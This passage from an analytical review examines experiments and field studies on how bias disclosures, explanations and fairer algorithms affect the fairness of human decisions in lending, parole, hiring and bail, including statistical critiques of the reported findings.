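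That participant had a point, but only because of how Goyal and colleagues built the data. The invented women repaid less often than the invented men, so approving 40% of women and 60% of men matched the records. Whether to correct for this depends on why the women repaid less often. If lenders had treated women unfairly in ways that made them less likely to repay, a fair-minded official would want to approve more of them. The disclosure covered only the approval rates and the rule, not the reason for the difference in repayment.

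The same problem affects the measured trade-off between fairness and accuracy. When the disclosure raised parity in the college version, accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. Goyal and colleagues estimated each applicant's chance of repaying from the loan details and the invented gender or college, so being a woman counts as evidence of late payment in the accuracy measure. A participant who approved more women to undo the bias would lose accuracy under this measure even if the bias was purely an artefact. The accuracy gain from explanations has the same weakness, because agreeing with a biased model raises measured accuracy when the measure shares the model's bias.

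### How much the null result can bear

The experiment does not rule out an effect from disclosure alone. In the gender version, the estimated effect of disclosure was +0.09 both with and without explanations. For colleges, the estimate with the gender link and no explanations was +0.06 (standard error 0.05), so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to +0.16. That range includes the significant result from the group with explanations.

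Goyal and colleagues tested the change in each group separately but did not test whether the changes differed. A rough calculation from their standard errors puts the difference between +0.16 and +0.06 at about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Their conclusion that disclosure works only with explanations is therefore weaker than the asterisks marking statistical significance suggest.

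The experiment also had no group that judged the second ten loans without a disclosure, so all the effects of disclosure come from comparing the same people before and after. By the second ten loans, participants had more practice and had just answered a survey that asked whether the system was fair across genders and which features might have led to bias. Practice is an unlikely explanation, since it should have changed approvals of men too, and these barely changed. The survey is a more plausible one, because a question about gender bias might lead someone to approve another woman even without a disclosure.

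One result does favour disclosure. People who trusted AI more at the start made less equal decisions during the first ten loans, but after the disclosure Goyal and colleagues no longer found this relationship. If this result holds up, a warning may matter most for officials who start out trusting AI the most.

### Explanations in earlier experiments

Other researchers had already found that explanations could make decisions less fair. *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) asked online participants to act as travel agents bidding for rooms in New York. They saw each host's race. An AI model estimated the lowest price the host would accept, and participants earned more if they bid low without going below that price. Some worked with a model that had learned to predict lower prices for Black hosts, and others with a model constrained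 to treat hosts of both races alike. The researchers did not warn participants about bias.

Among the 459 participants whose data Wang and colleagues kept, those with the more biased model bid less for rooms with Black hosts. The median difference was 8.2% of the client's budget, or about $16 on a $200 budget, compared with less than $1 for people who had the fairer model. Explanations widened the median difference from 1.1% of the budget to 2.3%, even though their coloured highlights showed that the biased model had marked a room down because its host was Black. Wang and colleagues suggest that people took the highlights as a sign that the model had found a real pattern.

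Part of the harm came through disparate interactions. When the biased model's price was lower than people would have bid without it, they moved their bids towards it more for Black hosts than for white hosts. This difference did not appear with the fairer model. As in the lending experiment, participants as a whole were still less biased than the model they used.

Explanations do not always make people more compliant. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl, first circulated in 2022 and published in a conference volume in 2024. When the system's explanations highlighted a protected feature such as gender, people thought the system less fair and overrode it more often, even when overriding made the final decisions less fair. They had noticed a problem with the system as a whole, but this did not help them identify which decisions it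 had affected.

### The parole experiment

Goyal's participants read the disclosure once, between two rounds of loans. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, put the warning next to every decision instead, and they report that it worked. Their participants were 48 Americans deciding whether to grant parole, split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

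The cases came from the Broward County data that ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS. Each profile had a name and a photograph of a face. Daish and colleagues copied each criminal history across race and sex, so that a Black woman and a white man were equally likely to have any given record and to have reoffended. Any difference in how participants treated the groups therefore had to come from the participants or from chance.

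Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order. In one, they decided alone. In another, they saw a recommendation to grant or deny parole. In the third, they saw a recommendation and a chart of the model's ethnic bias. A red line on the chart marked the overall bias, a bar for each feature showed how much that feature contributed, and a pop-up note described the consequences.

Daish and colleagues created the recommendations and charts themselves, without using a model. They balanced the recommendations to be right exactly half the time for every group, and drew the charts from random numbers, with half showing a large bias and half a small one. This kept the advice from favouring any group, but it also meant that participants could learn nothing useful from the advice or the charts.

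Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but Daish and colleagues reported a gain in fairness. For each participant, they calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between male and female candidates. They did the same for Black and white candidates and for several other measures. The average accuracy gap between the sexes was 24.5 percentage points for people deciding alone, 17.2 with recommendations and 11.0 with recommendations and charts. The gaps by race fell similarly.

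### Gaps that shrink by chance

Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. After only eight decisions, even a perfectly fair person will often show a large gap in accuracy between men and women by chance. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of being right about any candidate. With four men and four women, they might well get three men and two women right, a gap of 25 points. With 16 of each, they might just as easily get ten and nine right, a gap of about 6 points.

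The size of the average gap to expect from chance follows from a standard formula. If *p* is the person's accuracy and *n* the number of decisions about each sex, then

expected gap ≈ √(2/π) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The first square root, about 0.8, is the average distance from the center of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The second is the standard deviation of the difference between the two accuracy rates. For the eight decisions that people made alone, *n* is 4 and the expected gap is 0.8 × √(0.48/4), or 28 points.

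| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Decisions about each sex | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Gap expected from chance at 60% accuracy | 28 points | 20 points | 14 points |
| Reported accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Reported accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |

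This calculation is not in the paper. An exact count instead of the bell-curve approximation gives 27, 19 and 14. The reported gaps shrink in the same way and are slightly smaller than chance predicts, probably because some cases are easier than others, so people's scores vary less than coin tosses would.

The gap between how often participants denied parole to Black and white candidates is a more direct measure of bias, and it is also close to what chance alone would produce. The reported gaps were 27.1, 18.8 and 14.4 percentage points. Chance would produce average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points if participants denied half of all candidates, and 26, 19 and 13 if they denied 35%.

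A real bias would hardly show up in the shortest condition. Someone truly ten points more accurate about men than about women would have an expected gap of 29 points after eight decisions, compared with 28 for someone with no bias. Daish and colleagues report p-values as low as 0.0002 for the differences between conditions, but these are only evidence that the gaps differ, which different numbers of decisions alone can cause.

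Daish and colleagues saw that the unequal numbers of decisions might cause a problem. Before the study, they ran a simulation on synthetic data and found that the variability from the design was "non-significant". They give no figures and do not describe what the simulation compared, so it is hard to say why it missed the problem. It may have used the signed gap, in which a bias towards men cancels a bias towards women. On average, chance adds nothing to a signed gap, however few the decisions. After their pilot studies, Daish and colleagues switched from signed to absolute gaps so that opposite biases would not cancel out, but absolute gaps shrink with more decisions. Varying the order of the conditions does not help, because each condition kept its own number of decisions whatever the order.

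Other results also fit chance better than an effect of the charts. The charts were about ethnic bias, but the gaps between men and women shrank as well. The gaps also shrank when people saw recommendations with no chart. Daish and colleagues write that it "remains unclear why" participants became fairer when neither the advice nor the charts could help them.

The researchers could test the charts with the data they already have. The 32 decisions cover every combination of race, sex and outcome four times. Drawing one decision at random from each combination would give eight per participant, as in the condition without AI, so the gaps would be comparable. The signed gaps would also show whether participants as a group had favoured anyone to begin with.

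The paper's other positive result, that people became better at denying parole to the right candidates, has a similar problem. The share of denials that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts. But half of the candidates had reoffended, so the overall accuracy above 50% in the first condition means that more than half of all denials there were correct, not 45%. Averaging each participant's own percentage can give a lower figure, especially if the software recorded a zero for anyone who denied nobody, which is more likely in 8 decisions than in 32.

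Participants agreed with 59% of the recommendations without the bias charts and 57% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A better test would compare agreement when the chart showed a large bias with agreement when it showed a small one, but the paper does not report that. Participants also rated the system less usable with the charts, giving it 65 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, compared with 73 without them.

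### Warnings when people can check the answer

Warnings have worked better in tasks where people can see for themselves that the machine is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants in three experiments sorted pictures of tissue samples into healthy and diseased, using a rule about the proportion of dark and light cells. Both the disease and the AI system that advised them were fictitious. The system was biased in that it repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, either calling healthy samples diseased or the reverse, and not in how it treated different groups of people.

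In the first experiment, with 175 people, one group read that the system was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. The people who read about errors followed fewer wrong suggestions. They also absorbed less of the system's bias, which Vicente and Matute measured by having everyone classify 25 more samples without help. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be wrong and biased also reduced how much bias people absorbed.

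The third experiment added people who worked alone throughout. They made fewer errors than people who had an AI assistant and a warning. A warning can therefore reduce the harm from a biased assistant, but people may still do better without the assistant.

These warnings were useful because participants could check a suggestion they doubted, which the loan task did not allow. Someone who doubts a suggestion about a tissue sample can look at the cells again and apply the rule. There is nothing similar to examine when the model predicts that a woman will repay late, and the prediction might be right for her and wrong for the next applicant. Knowing that the model is too harsh on women overall does not help a participant tell which predictions are wrong.

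The experiments also produced conflicting results on whether bias lingers. Wang and colleagues had participants make ten bids with a model and then ten without it. In the second set, they found no significant difference among people who had used the biased model, the fairer one or none. They thought that ten bids without feedback might be too few for participants to learn from the model. Vicente and Matute's participants had 60 rounds with a model, and in earlier work the same researchers had found that people repeated a machine's errors after it was gone. An official who uses a risk score every day for years has exposure closer to the 60 rounds than to the ten.

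Outside tasks with a correct answer, the evidence on warnings is mostly discouraging. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes a study in which about 2,500 people consulted an AI system while writing about topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Their views moved towards the system's position even when the researchers had warned them about its bias. In hiring, University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that 528 people who chose among job candidates with simulated AI advice reproduced the bias in that advice. That experiment shows the size of the problem but did not test disclosure.

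### People who would rather not know

Goyal and colleagues showed everyone the disclosure and asked questions to check that people had understood it. Real officials can often decide whether to look. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers for a private American lender and let many of them choose how much to find out. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, the 2,512 participants compared pairs of applicants for a $10,000 loan. The AI system had rated one applicant's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the system's recommendation or override it and approve both loans.

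When an explanation revealed that the system had penalized a borrower for being a woman or not being white, participants were more likely to override the system. Designers of disclosures hope for this response, but it seems to contradict Goyal's finding that explanations made approvals less equal. The results may differ because Chan's participants saw two borrowers side by side and could help the one the system had penalized without rejecting the other, whereas Goyal's participants judged one person at a time.

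According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of Chan's participants chose to see the system's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation when they had the option. People whose bonus depended on repayment wanted the prediction more than others did and the explanation less. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to auditing for fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people with neutral pay. This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. The participants with money at stake therefore seem to have been avoiding the discovery that the profitable choice was discriminatory, rather than the extra reading.

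A second experiment found a less self-interested reason for ignoring explanations. Participants considered a loan that the system had labelled high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and said what they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the cause. They then found out for free that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because anyone who learned that the gap had caused the label would now know to give the label less weight. But the average amount participants would pay fell by about a quarter. It rose by about as much only when Chan explained this reasoning to them.

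To use a bias disclosure, an official needs the same kind of reasoning, because they have to combine a fact about the model with the information in one applicant's file. People at least don't have to choose to open the Wisconsin notice, because it appears in every report that contains a COMPAS score. If a lender puts its fairness audit behind a link and pays its staff based on loan repayment, many of them probably won't open it.

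Some of the more encouraging evidence from real workplaces does not involve disclosure. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI system's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Professional loan officers may have information about an applicant that the model lacks, which can give them grounds to question its recommendations. Goyal's participants had only the few facts on the screen, nearly all of which the model had already used.

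## Giving professionals a fairer algorithm: a formal model and the European Commission's experiment

An agency can repair a biased algorithm instead of warning people about it. The simplest repair is to delete the protected characteristic, so that a man and a woman with the same record get the same score. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) showed mathematically that this repair can make decisions less equal when a person with mistaken beliefs has the final say. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, later tested a system repaired this way on hiring and lending professionals.

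### Why deleting the group can backfire

The decision-maker in the model wants only to estimate an outcome as accurately as possible. She starts with a belief about the average outcome in each of two groups. An algorithm then shows her the average outcome in past records of people with the same characteristics as the person she is judging. A group-blind algorithm includes everyone with those characteristics, while a group-aware algorithm includes only those in the person's own group. She combines this average with her belief as probability theory prescribes, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

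In an example with invented numbers, a manager estimates how job applicants will score on a skills test. Among applicants with a certain CV, group A averages 64 and group B averages 60. The manager believes the averages are 66 and 54. She is right that group A does better, but she thinks the gap is 12 points when it is 4. The firm has the scores of 150 past applicants with this CV, half from each group, and she gives these records three times as much weight as her own belief.

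The group-blind algorithm shows her 62 for every applicant. She had expected an overall average of 60, so she moves three quarters of the way to 62 and adds 1.5 points to her estimate for each group. She learns nothing about the gap between the groups, so she still believes it is 12 points. The group-aware algorithm shows her 64 for an applicant from group A and 60 for one from group B. She again moves three quarters of the way to the figures shown, lowering her estimate for group A from 66 to 64.5 and raising her estimate for group B from 54 to 58.5. The gap falls to 6 points.

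With group-aware advice, the final gap is a weighted average:

final gap = (1 − *w*) × believed gap + *w* × gap in the records

Here *w* is the weight on the records, which Gillis and colleagues derive as

*w* = (*n*/2)τ² / (σ² + (*n*/2)τ²)

where *n* is the number of records, σ is the spread of individual scores and τ measures how unsure the manager is about each group's average. With 150 records, a σ of 10 and a τ of 2, *w* is 300/400, or three quarters. With group-blind advice, the weight on the records is zero as far as the gap is concerned, however many records there are.

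| | Estimate for group A | Estimate for group B | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind algorithm alone | 62 | 62 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Group-aware algorithm alone | 64 | 60 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Manager alone | 66 | 54 | 12 | 20.0 |
| Manager with group-blind advice | 67.5 | 55.5 | 12 | 16.6 |
| Manager with group-aware advice | 64.5 | 58.5 | 6 | 2.0 |

(The last column leaves out the variation between individual applicants, which no estimate of an average could remove.)

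If the firm let the algorithm decide, deleting the group variable would reduce the gap from 4 to 0 but lose some accuracy, which is the trade-off that designers of fair algorithms usually expect. When the manager decides, the same deletion doubles the gap from 6 to 12 and makes her estimates much less accurate. Gillis and colleagues prove that whenever the decision-maker overestimates a real gap and the algorithm has enough records, group-aware advice leads to more equal and more accurate decisions than group-blind advice does.

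Group-blind advice can even leave the gap wider than no advice would. In the example the manager is equally unsure about both groups. If she were surer about group B than about group A, she would put most of the good news about the overall average down to group A, and the gap would grow beyond 12. (This variation is not in the paper.)

The result depends heavily on what the decision-maker believes beforehand. A manager who thought that the groups scored the same would still estimate a gap of 0 after using the group-blind algorithm, but the group-aware one would raise her estimate to 3. An agency would need to know its officials' beliefs to say which algorithm would produce more equal decisions, and few agencies do. The model also assumes that the manager wants to be accurate. Better information about group B will not change the mind of a manager who simply prefers group A.

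The group-aware algorithm will also pass on bias in the records, for example if group B scores lower because the people who marked the test were biased. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that the law may forbid an algorithm from using the characteristic at all. They expect the same problem with proxies, since removing a college or a postcode can also remove information that would have corrected a mistaken belief. They also cite Morgan and Pass (2019), who proved that in a related setting a classifier and the person using it can both avoid discrimination only in trivial cases.

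### Guessing maths scores

Gillis and colleagues then ran an experiment, whose results they call preliminary. They recruited 1,241 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. These people made 14,248 guesses about how well others had done on a six-question maths test, which an earlier study had given to 207 men and 189 women. Each participant judged up to 12 test-takers and saw each one's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people, which stood in for an algorithm. More accurate guesses earned more money.

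The six conditions differed in whose scores went into that average. It covered all test-takers, those of about the same age, or those of about the same age and education. In each case it included either both men and women or only the test-taker's own gender.

Women had done better than men on the test, but participants who saw mixed averages guessed, on average, that women had done worse. This difference was smaller when the average took more characteristics into account. Among participants who saw gender-specific averages, the difference between guesses for women and men was indistinguishable from zero. The mixed averages were the same for both genders and the gender-specific ones were higher for women, so guesses were more equal when the advice differed by gender.

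The cause differed somewhat from the one in the model, however. The profiles in these results are weighted to match the original test-takers, among whom fewer women than men had a four-year degree. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women of the same age and education, participants who saw mixed averages rated them about equally. These participants guessed too low for women as a whole because they misjudged how education and maths scores are related among women, and apparently not because they believed women were worse at maths than similar men.

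In that like-for-like comparison, the gender-specific averages widened the gap, this time in women's favour. The theorem concerns this kind of gap, between people who differ only in their group. The participants resembled the manager who believes there is no gap until the algorithm shows one, though their guesses about women became more accurate. The experiment is good evidence that a gap in the advice need not carry over into the decision. It does not show group-aware advice correcting a prejudice, because the participants showed none in this comparison.

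### How the Commission's researchers built a fair system

The people who made the maths guesses were online volunteers, and the advice they saw was a simple average. The Joint Research Centre instead recruited people who worked in human resources and banking, and trained real models for them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues described the experiment in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and at greater length in a 2025 Commission report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

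The European Commission's researchers first recruited real people to serve as applicants. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up small numbers, a task that measured how good an employee each would be. They completed 61 sums on average. To measure how good a borrower each would be, the researchers also gave them a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and let them decide how much to pay back. On average, they paid back 108 points.

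The researchers then trained two systems for hiring and two for lending. Each was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and was designed to identify the top 30% of applicants. The "generic" systems used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an "interview score" from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. Both favoured men strongly and Germans more mildly.

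To build the fair systems, the researchers first tried reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight to break the link between group and outcome. They could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time, so they deleted both characteristics, which makes the fair systems group-blind in Gillis's sense. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5% for lending and from 91.3% to 84.5% for hiring. Gaudeul and colleagues warn that all these figures may be too high, because they had too few applicants to set some aside for a separate test. The fair lending system gave the most weight to income, which could act as a proxy for gender.

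In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals chose between two applicants 12 times, as employers or as lenders. The researchers assigned 460 of them to work alone, 474 to use a fair system and 477 to use a generic one. The applicants in each pair usually differed in gender or nationality, but not both. Professionals with a system saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, on a five-step scale from two minuses to two pluses. Each professional's bonus depended on how well one of the applicants they had chosen performed.

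The researchers also gave the generic group a form of bias disclosure, telling them that their system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The fair group read that its system minimised the influence of both. In a survey afterwards, the two groups rated their systems about equally for fairness.

### Following both systems equally, and not very much

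Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that professionals would follow the fair system more often than the biased one. The professionals followed the two equally often, but they hardly followed either, so the equal rates are not a sign of blind trust in the biased system. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, the widest difference the researchers allowed, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for someone who ignored the system. By contrast, the volunteers in Green and Chen's first experiment moved 61% of the way to the score.

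Ignoring the advice was expensive, as the applicants' results show.

| | No advice | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants professionals chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants the system recommended | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums completed by the applicants professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums completed by the applicants the system recommended | n/a | 61.2 | 64.8 |

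Professionals working alone did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and neither system improved their choices. The table also shows that applicants recommended by the fair systems repaid about five points less, and completed between three and four fewer sums, than those recommended by the generic systems. Applicants recommended by the fair hiring system barely outperformed the average applicant. Since the professionals mostly did not follow the recommendations, their employers would not actually have seen this drop in performance.

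### What the systems did to gender and nationality gaps

Unaided, the professionals tended to favour women. When a man and a woman were otherwise alike, they chose the woman about 54% of the time (a regression effect of 0.042). Being a woman helped an applicant slightly more than moving one step up the four-step interview scale. This is surprising because, before making any choices, 51% of the professionals had said that they would favour men.

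Nationality affected the German professionals' choices more than the Italians'. The same regression implies that, without advice, Germans chose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, while Italians did so about 51% of the time.

Professionals who used the fair system favoured neither gender. The generic system, which favoured men, pushed choices towards men and away from Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues show the effects of advice in a chart, not a table, but the strongest recommendation moved choices by about five percentage points. The professionals' own lean towards women was about four points, so the advice had a large enough effect to cancel a bias of that size, even though people mostly ignored it.

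It is less certain than the published summaries suggest that the fair system removed the gender bias. The 0.042 for unaided professionals has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, which implies a standard error of about 0.02. If the estimate for people with the fair system is about as imprecise, the difference between a lean of 0.042 and no lean is 1.4 to 1.8 standard errors, which chance could produce. This is a rough calculation, not one Gaudeul and colleagues report. The shift under the generic system is probably more secure, at least if it went past equality.

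The two accounts of the study differ on how the generic system affected gender discrimination. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues write that it turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. The main analysis in the Commission report describes a reduced lean towards women, with a reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female professionals. The report is also inconsistent about nationality. According to one passage, the generic system's bias against Italians changed the choices of Italian professionals more than those of German professionals, but according to the next, it influenced the Germans more. The first version would be more worrying, because the Italian professionals had shown no bias against Italians without advice.

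The fair system did not remove professionals' existing preferences. Before choosing, each professional had ranked the characteristics that mattered to them and named the type of applicant they favoured. Those who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, and this relationship was about equally strong with the fair system, the generic system or no system. German professionals using the fair system were as biased against Italians as those working without a system.

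This mixed result only partly fits the model of Gillis and colleagues. The model predicts that a group-blind system will leave the user's own gap unchanged, as happened for nationality. The gender gap disappeared, though that may have been chance. One possible explanation is that the fair system's display listed gender as irrelevant, which implies something about the difference between men and women, whereas users in the model see only an average. Germans' preference for German applicants may have had little to do with beliefs about performance. On average, the professionals rated Germans and Italians almost equally honest, hard-working and reliable, although those in Germany leaned slightly towards Germans.

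Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a precise and unbiased system might help a prejudiced person discriminate more efficiently, an idea they take from a 2023 paper by Khan. They give the example of an employer who hires a man unless the woman is at least two points better. If the woman would produce work of quality 7 and the man 6, an employer with an accurate system sees these scores and hires the man. Without the system, the employer has to guess, and may guess 8 and 5 and hire the woman by luck. If this happened in the experiment, stated preferences should have affected decisions more among people with a system than among people without one. The experiment found no such difference, but it was a weak test of the idea because the professionals barely used the advice.

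### What this does to Green and Chen's argument

The Commission's results support Green and Chen's main point. Germans still favoured Germans when they used a system built without gender and nationality, so an audit of the system would not have shown how fair the decisions were. Human review also failed, because the professionals' choices moved in the direction of the generic system's bias even though they knew it could lead them to discriminate.

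But changing the algorithm helped, which is harder to reconcile with the view that the fairness of a score is "of only indirect concern". Professionals with the fair system made choices that were closer to equal between men and women than those with the generic system or none, though the difference may have been due to chance. A fairer model had also helped in the experiment with travel agents. In both cases the fairer algorithm reduced the harm that the biased one would have done, without anyone needing to recognise a mistake, but it did less to counter the prejudices people already had.

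The fair system had a small effect partly because every system in this experiment had a small effect. In an agency whose staff follow advice more closely, a biased algorithm would probably do more harm, and fixing it would help more.

### Employers' interests first

Thirteen of the professionals later gave hour-long interviews, going through some of the choices again and thinking aloud. They liked AI for processing data, trusted it less for recommending decisions, and trusted it least for judging people's character. They believed they could weigh a candidate's whole situation better than a system could. The experiment's results do not support that belief, but the professionals saw only six facts about each applicant and could not meet any of them.

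When the interviewer showed participants that a recommendation rested on gender or nationality, some objected and others judged it by whether it served the company. Several would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it was part of their employer's strategy. One German participant asked whose perspective the system should take and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

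This adds a motive that the laboratory studies of volunteers could not show. Green and Chen's participants had no employer. A loan officer might notice the bias, know how to correct it and still leave it alone because nobody has told them to correct it. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this is among the 1,411. But it resembles Chan's finding that people paid according to repayment preferred not to look at an explanation that might reveal discrimination.

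Company policy seems to have given the professionals little guidance. In the survey, 71% said that their company had a diversity policy, but most of those interviewed did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI. They asked for guidance on when to override a system, and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of the decisions people make with AI. On this evidence, monitoring matters most, because testing the system will not reveal a gap that comes from the user. It also demands more than the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

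### Biased and neutral advice about job candidates

The more people rely on advice, the more its bias matters. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) compared biased with neutral advice in a résumé-screening experiment with 528 people. Each participant read a job description and the résumés of five candidates. Two were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified and included to disguise the study's purpose. The recommendations appeared to come from an AI system with either no racial bias or a moderate or severe bias towards white or non-white candidates.

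People with no advice, or with neutral advice, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. HR Dive reported that people given moderately biased advice made choices as biased as the advice, and that those given severely biased advice made choices only slightly less biased than the advice. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants given severely biased advice picked the system's preferred candidates about 90% of the time.

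This is far from the 55% in the Commission's experiment, though the two figures measure slightly different things. The experiments' designs probably explain much of the difference. Wilson's four serious candidates were all plausible, so participants lost nothing by following the advice and avoided a hard choice. In the Commission's experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had just written down which of these they cared about. They therefore had their own opinions to weigh against the system's grades, and they also had money at stake.

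Lead author Kyra Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Wilson and colleagues also found that, in some circumstances, the recommendations could sway even people who thought them poor or unimportant. In the Commission's experiment, how much professionals said they had relied on the system was also unrelated to how much they had followed it. An employer therefore cannot find out from recruiters' own accounts whether a biased tool is influencing them.

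The experiment also provides the clearest case for repairing the algorithm. With severely biased advice, participants chose almost entirely in line with the system's bias, but with neutral advice they chose both groups equally. Human review removed very little of the bias. Wilson's team argue in a Brookings commentary on their study, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for this reason. However, participants without advice were already even-handed, so the experiment cannot show whether a neutral system would correct recruiters who discriminate on their own.

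Gaudeul and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, which used two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. The study found that using AI narrowed the gender gap by correcting evaluators' beliefs about women and by encouraging more women to apply, because they expected fairer treatment. The first effect is the kind of correction that Gillis and colleagues' model describes. Experiments that use a fixed set of applicant profiles cannot measure the second.

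Recruiters doing their normal work can also be fairer than the tool they use. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of finding candidates on a working recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database by hand, an AI system matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The lists that recruiters compiled were fairer by gender than the system's, and the more the recruiters deliberated, the fairer the outcome. The results from Wilson's participants would suggest the opposite.

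The recruiters who searched by hand built their own lists, while Wilson's participants reacted to a list that a system had already ranked. Green and Chen's volunteers also did better when they made a prediction before seeing the score. But if the recruiters chose when to search by hand, they may have done so for different jobs from the ones they left to the matching system, and the jobs could partly explain the fairness of their lists. Randomly assigning vacancies to the three methods would separate the effect of the method from that of the jobs.

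## Judges with risk scores in Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County

Real judges often override risk scores, so a score's effect on racial disparities in court depends heavily on which defendants they do this for. Disparate interactions could take the same two forms as in the laboratory. A score might change decisions more for Black defendants than for white defendants, or judges might depart from the same score in different directions for the two groups.

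### Kentucky's 2011 mandate

Kentucky judges set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a booking, a court officer called a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and got a decision in a few minutes. The officer had filled in a checklist, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, which added points for factors such as a missed court date or a pending case. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the points.

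In June 2011, Kentucky's House Bill 463 required judges to consider each defendant's risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Megan Stevenson, a law professor then at George Mason University, studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The recommendation covered about 90% of defendants, but the share judges released without money bail rose only to about 35%. By early 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Missed court dates and pretrial arrests also rose somewhat.

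The number of people released from jail changed even less, partly because some defendants could always pay bail. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the actual rise was 4 points. Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) also found little change in detention or money bail after a large county in the southeastern United States adopted a pretrial tool, largely because judges often replaced its recommendations with harsher terms.

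Stevenson found that Kentucky's law had no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for different trends in different regions. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the law widened the racial gap in bail decisions. Albright compared cases that received the new recommendation (scores below 14) with higher-scoring cases that did not, before and after June 2011, using the higher-scoring cases to estimate roughly what would have happened to the others without a recommendation. Running this comparison separately by race, Albright found that the recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores.

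The two results are closer than they sound. Both researchers found that the response to the law varied from place to place, and Albright traces the wider gap mainly to judges who saw more Black defendants and responded less to the recommendation. Suppose that one judge sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants, all with a score of 8, and another sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants with the same score. Before the law, both release 30% of each group without money bail. Afterwards the first judge releases 60% of each group and the second releases 40%. Neither judge treats the races differently, but across the two courts 56% of white defendants and 44% of Black defendants now go home without money bail. A statewide comparison finds a new gap of 12 points, and a comparison within each court finds none. (These numbers are invented.)

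Stevenson adjusts for regional trends, which removes much of this kind of gap, while Albright's statewide comparison keeps it. Stevenson also followed detention for several years, as the law's effect faded, whereas Albright followed bail decisions up to June 2013.

Stevenson's study therefore does not support disparate interactions, and Albright's 2024 result supports them only in part. Identical advice had unequal effects, but mostly not because the same judge responded differently to the same score. Race could still be the reason. Albright suggests that a recommendation gives judges less political cover in racially mixed places, so they are more reluctant to rely on it there.

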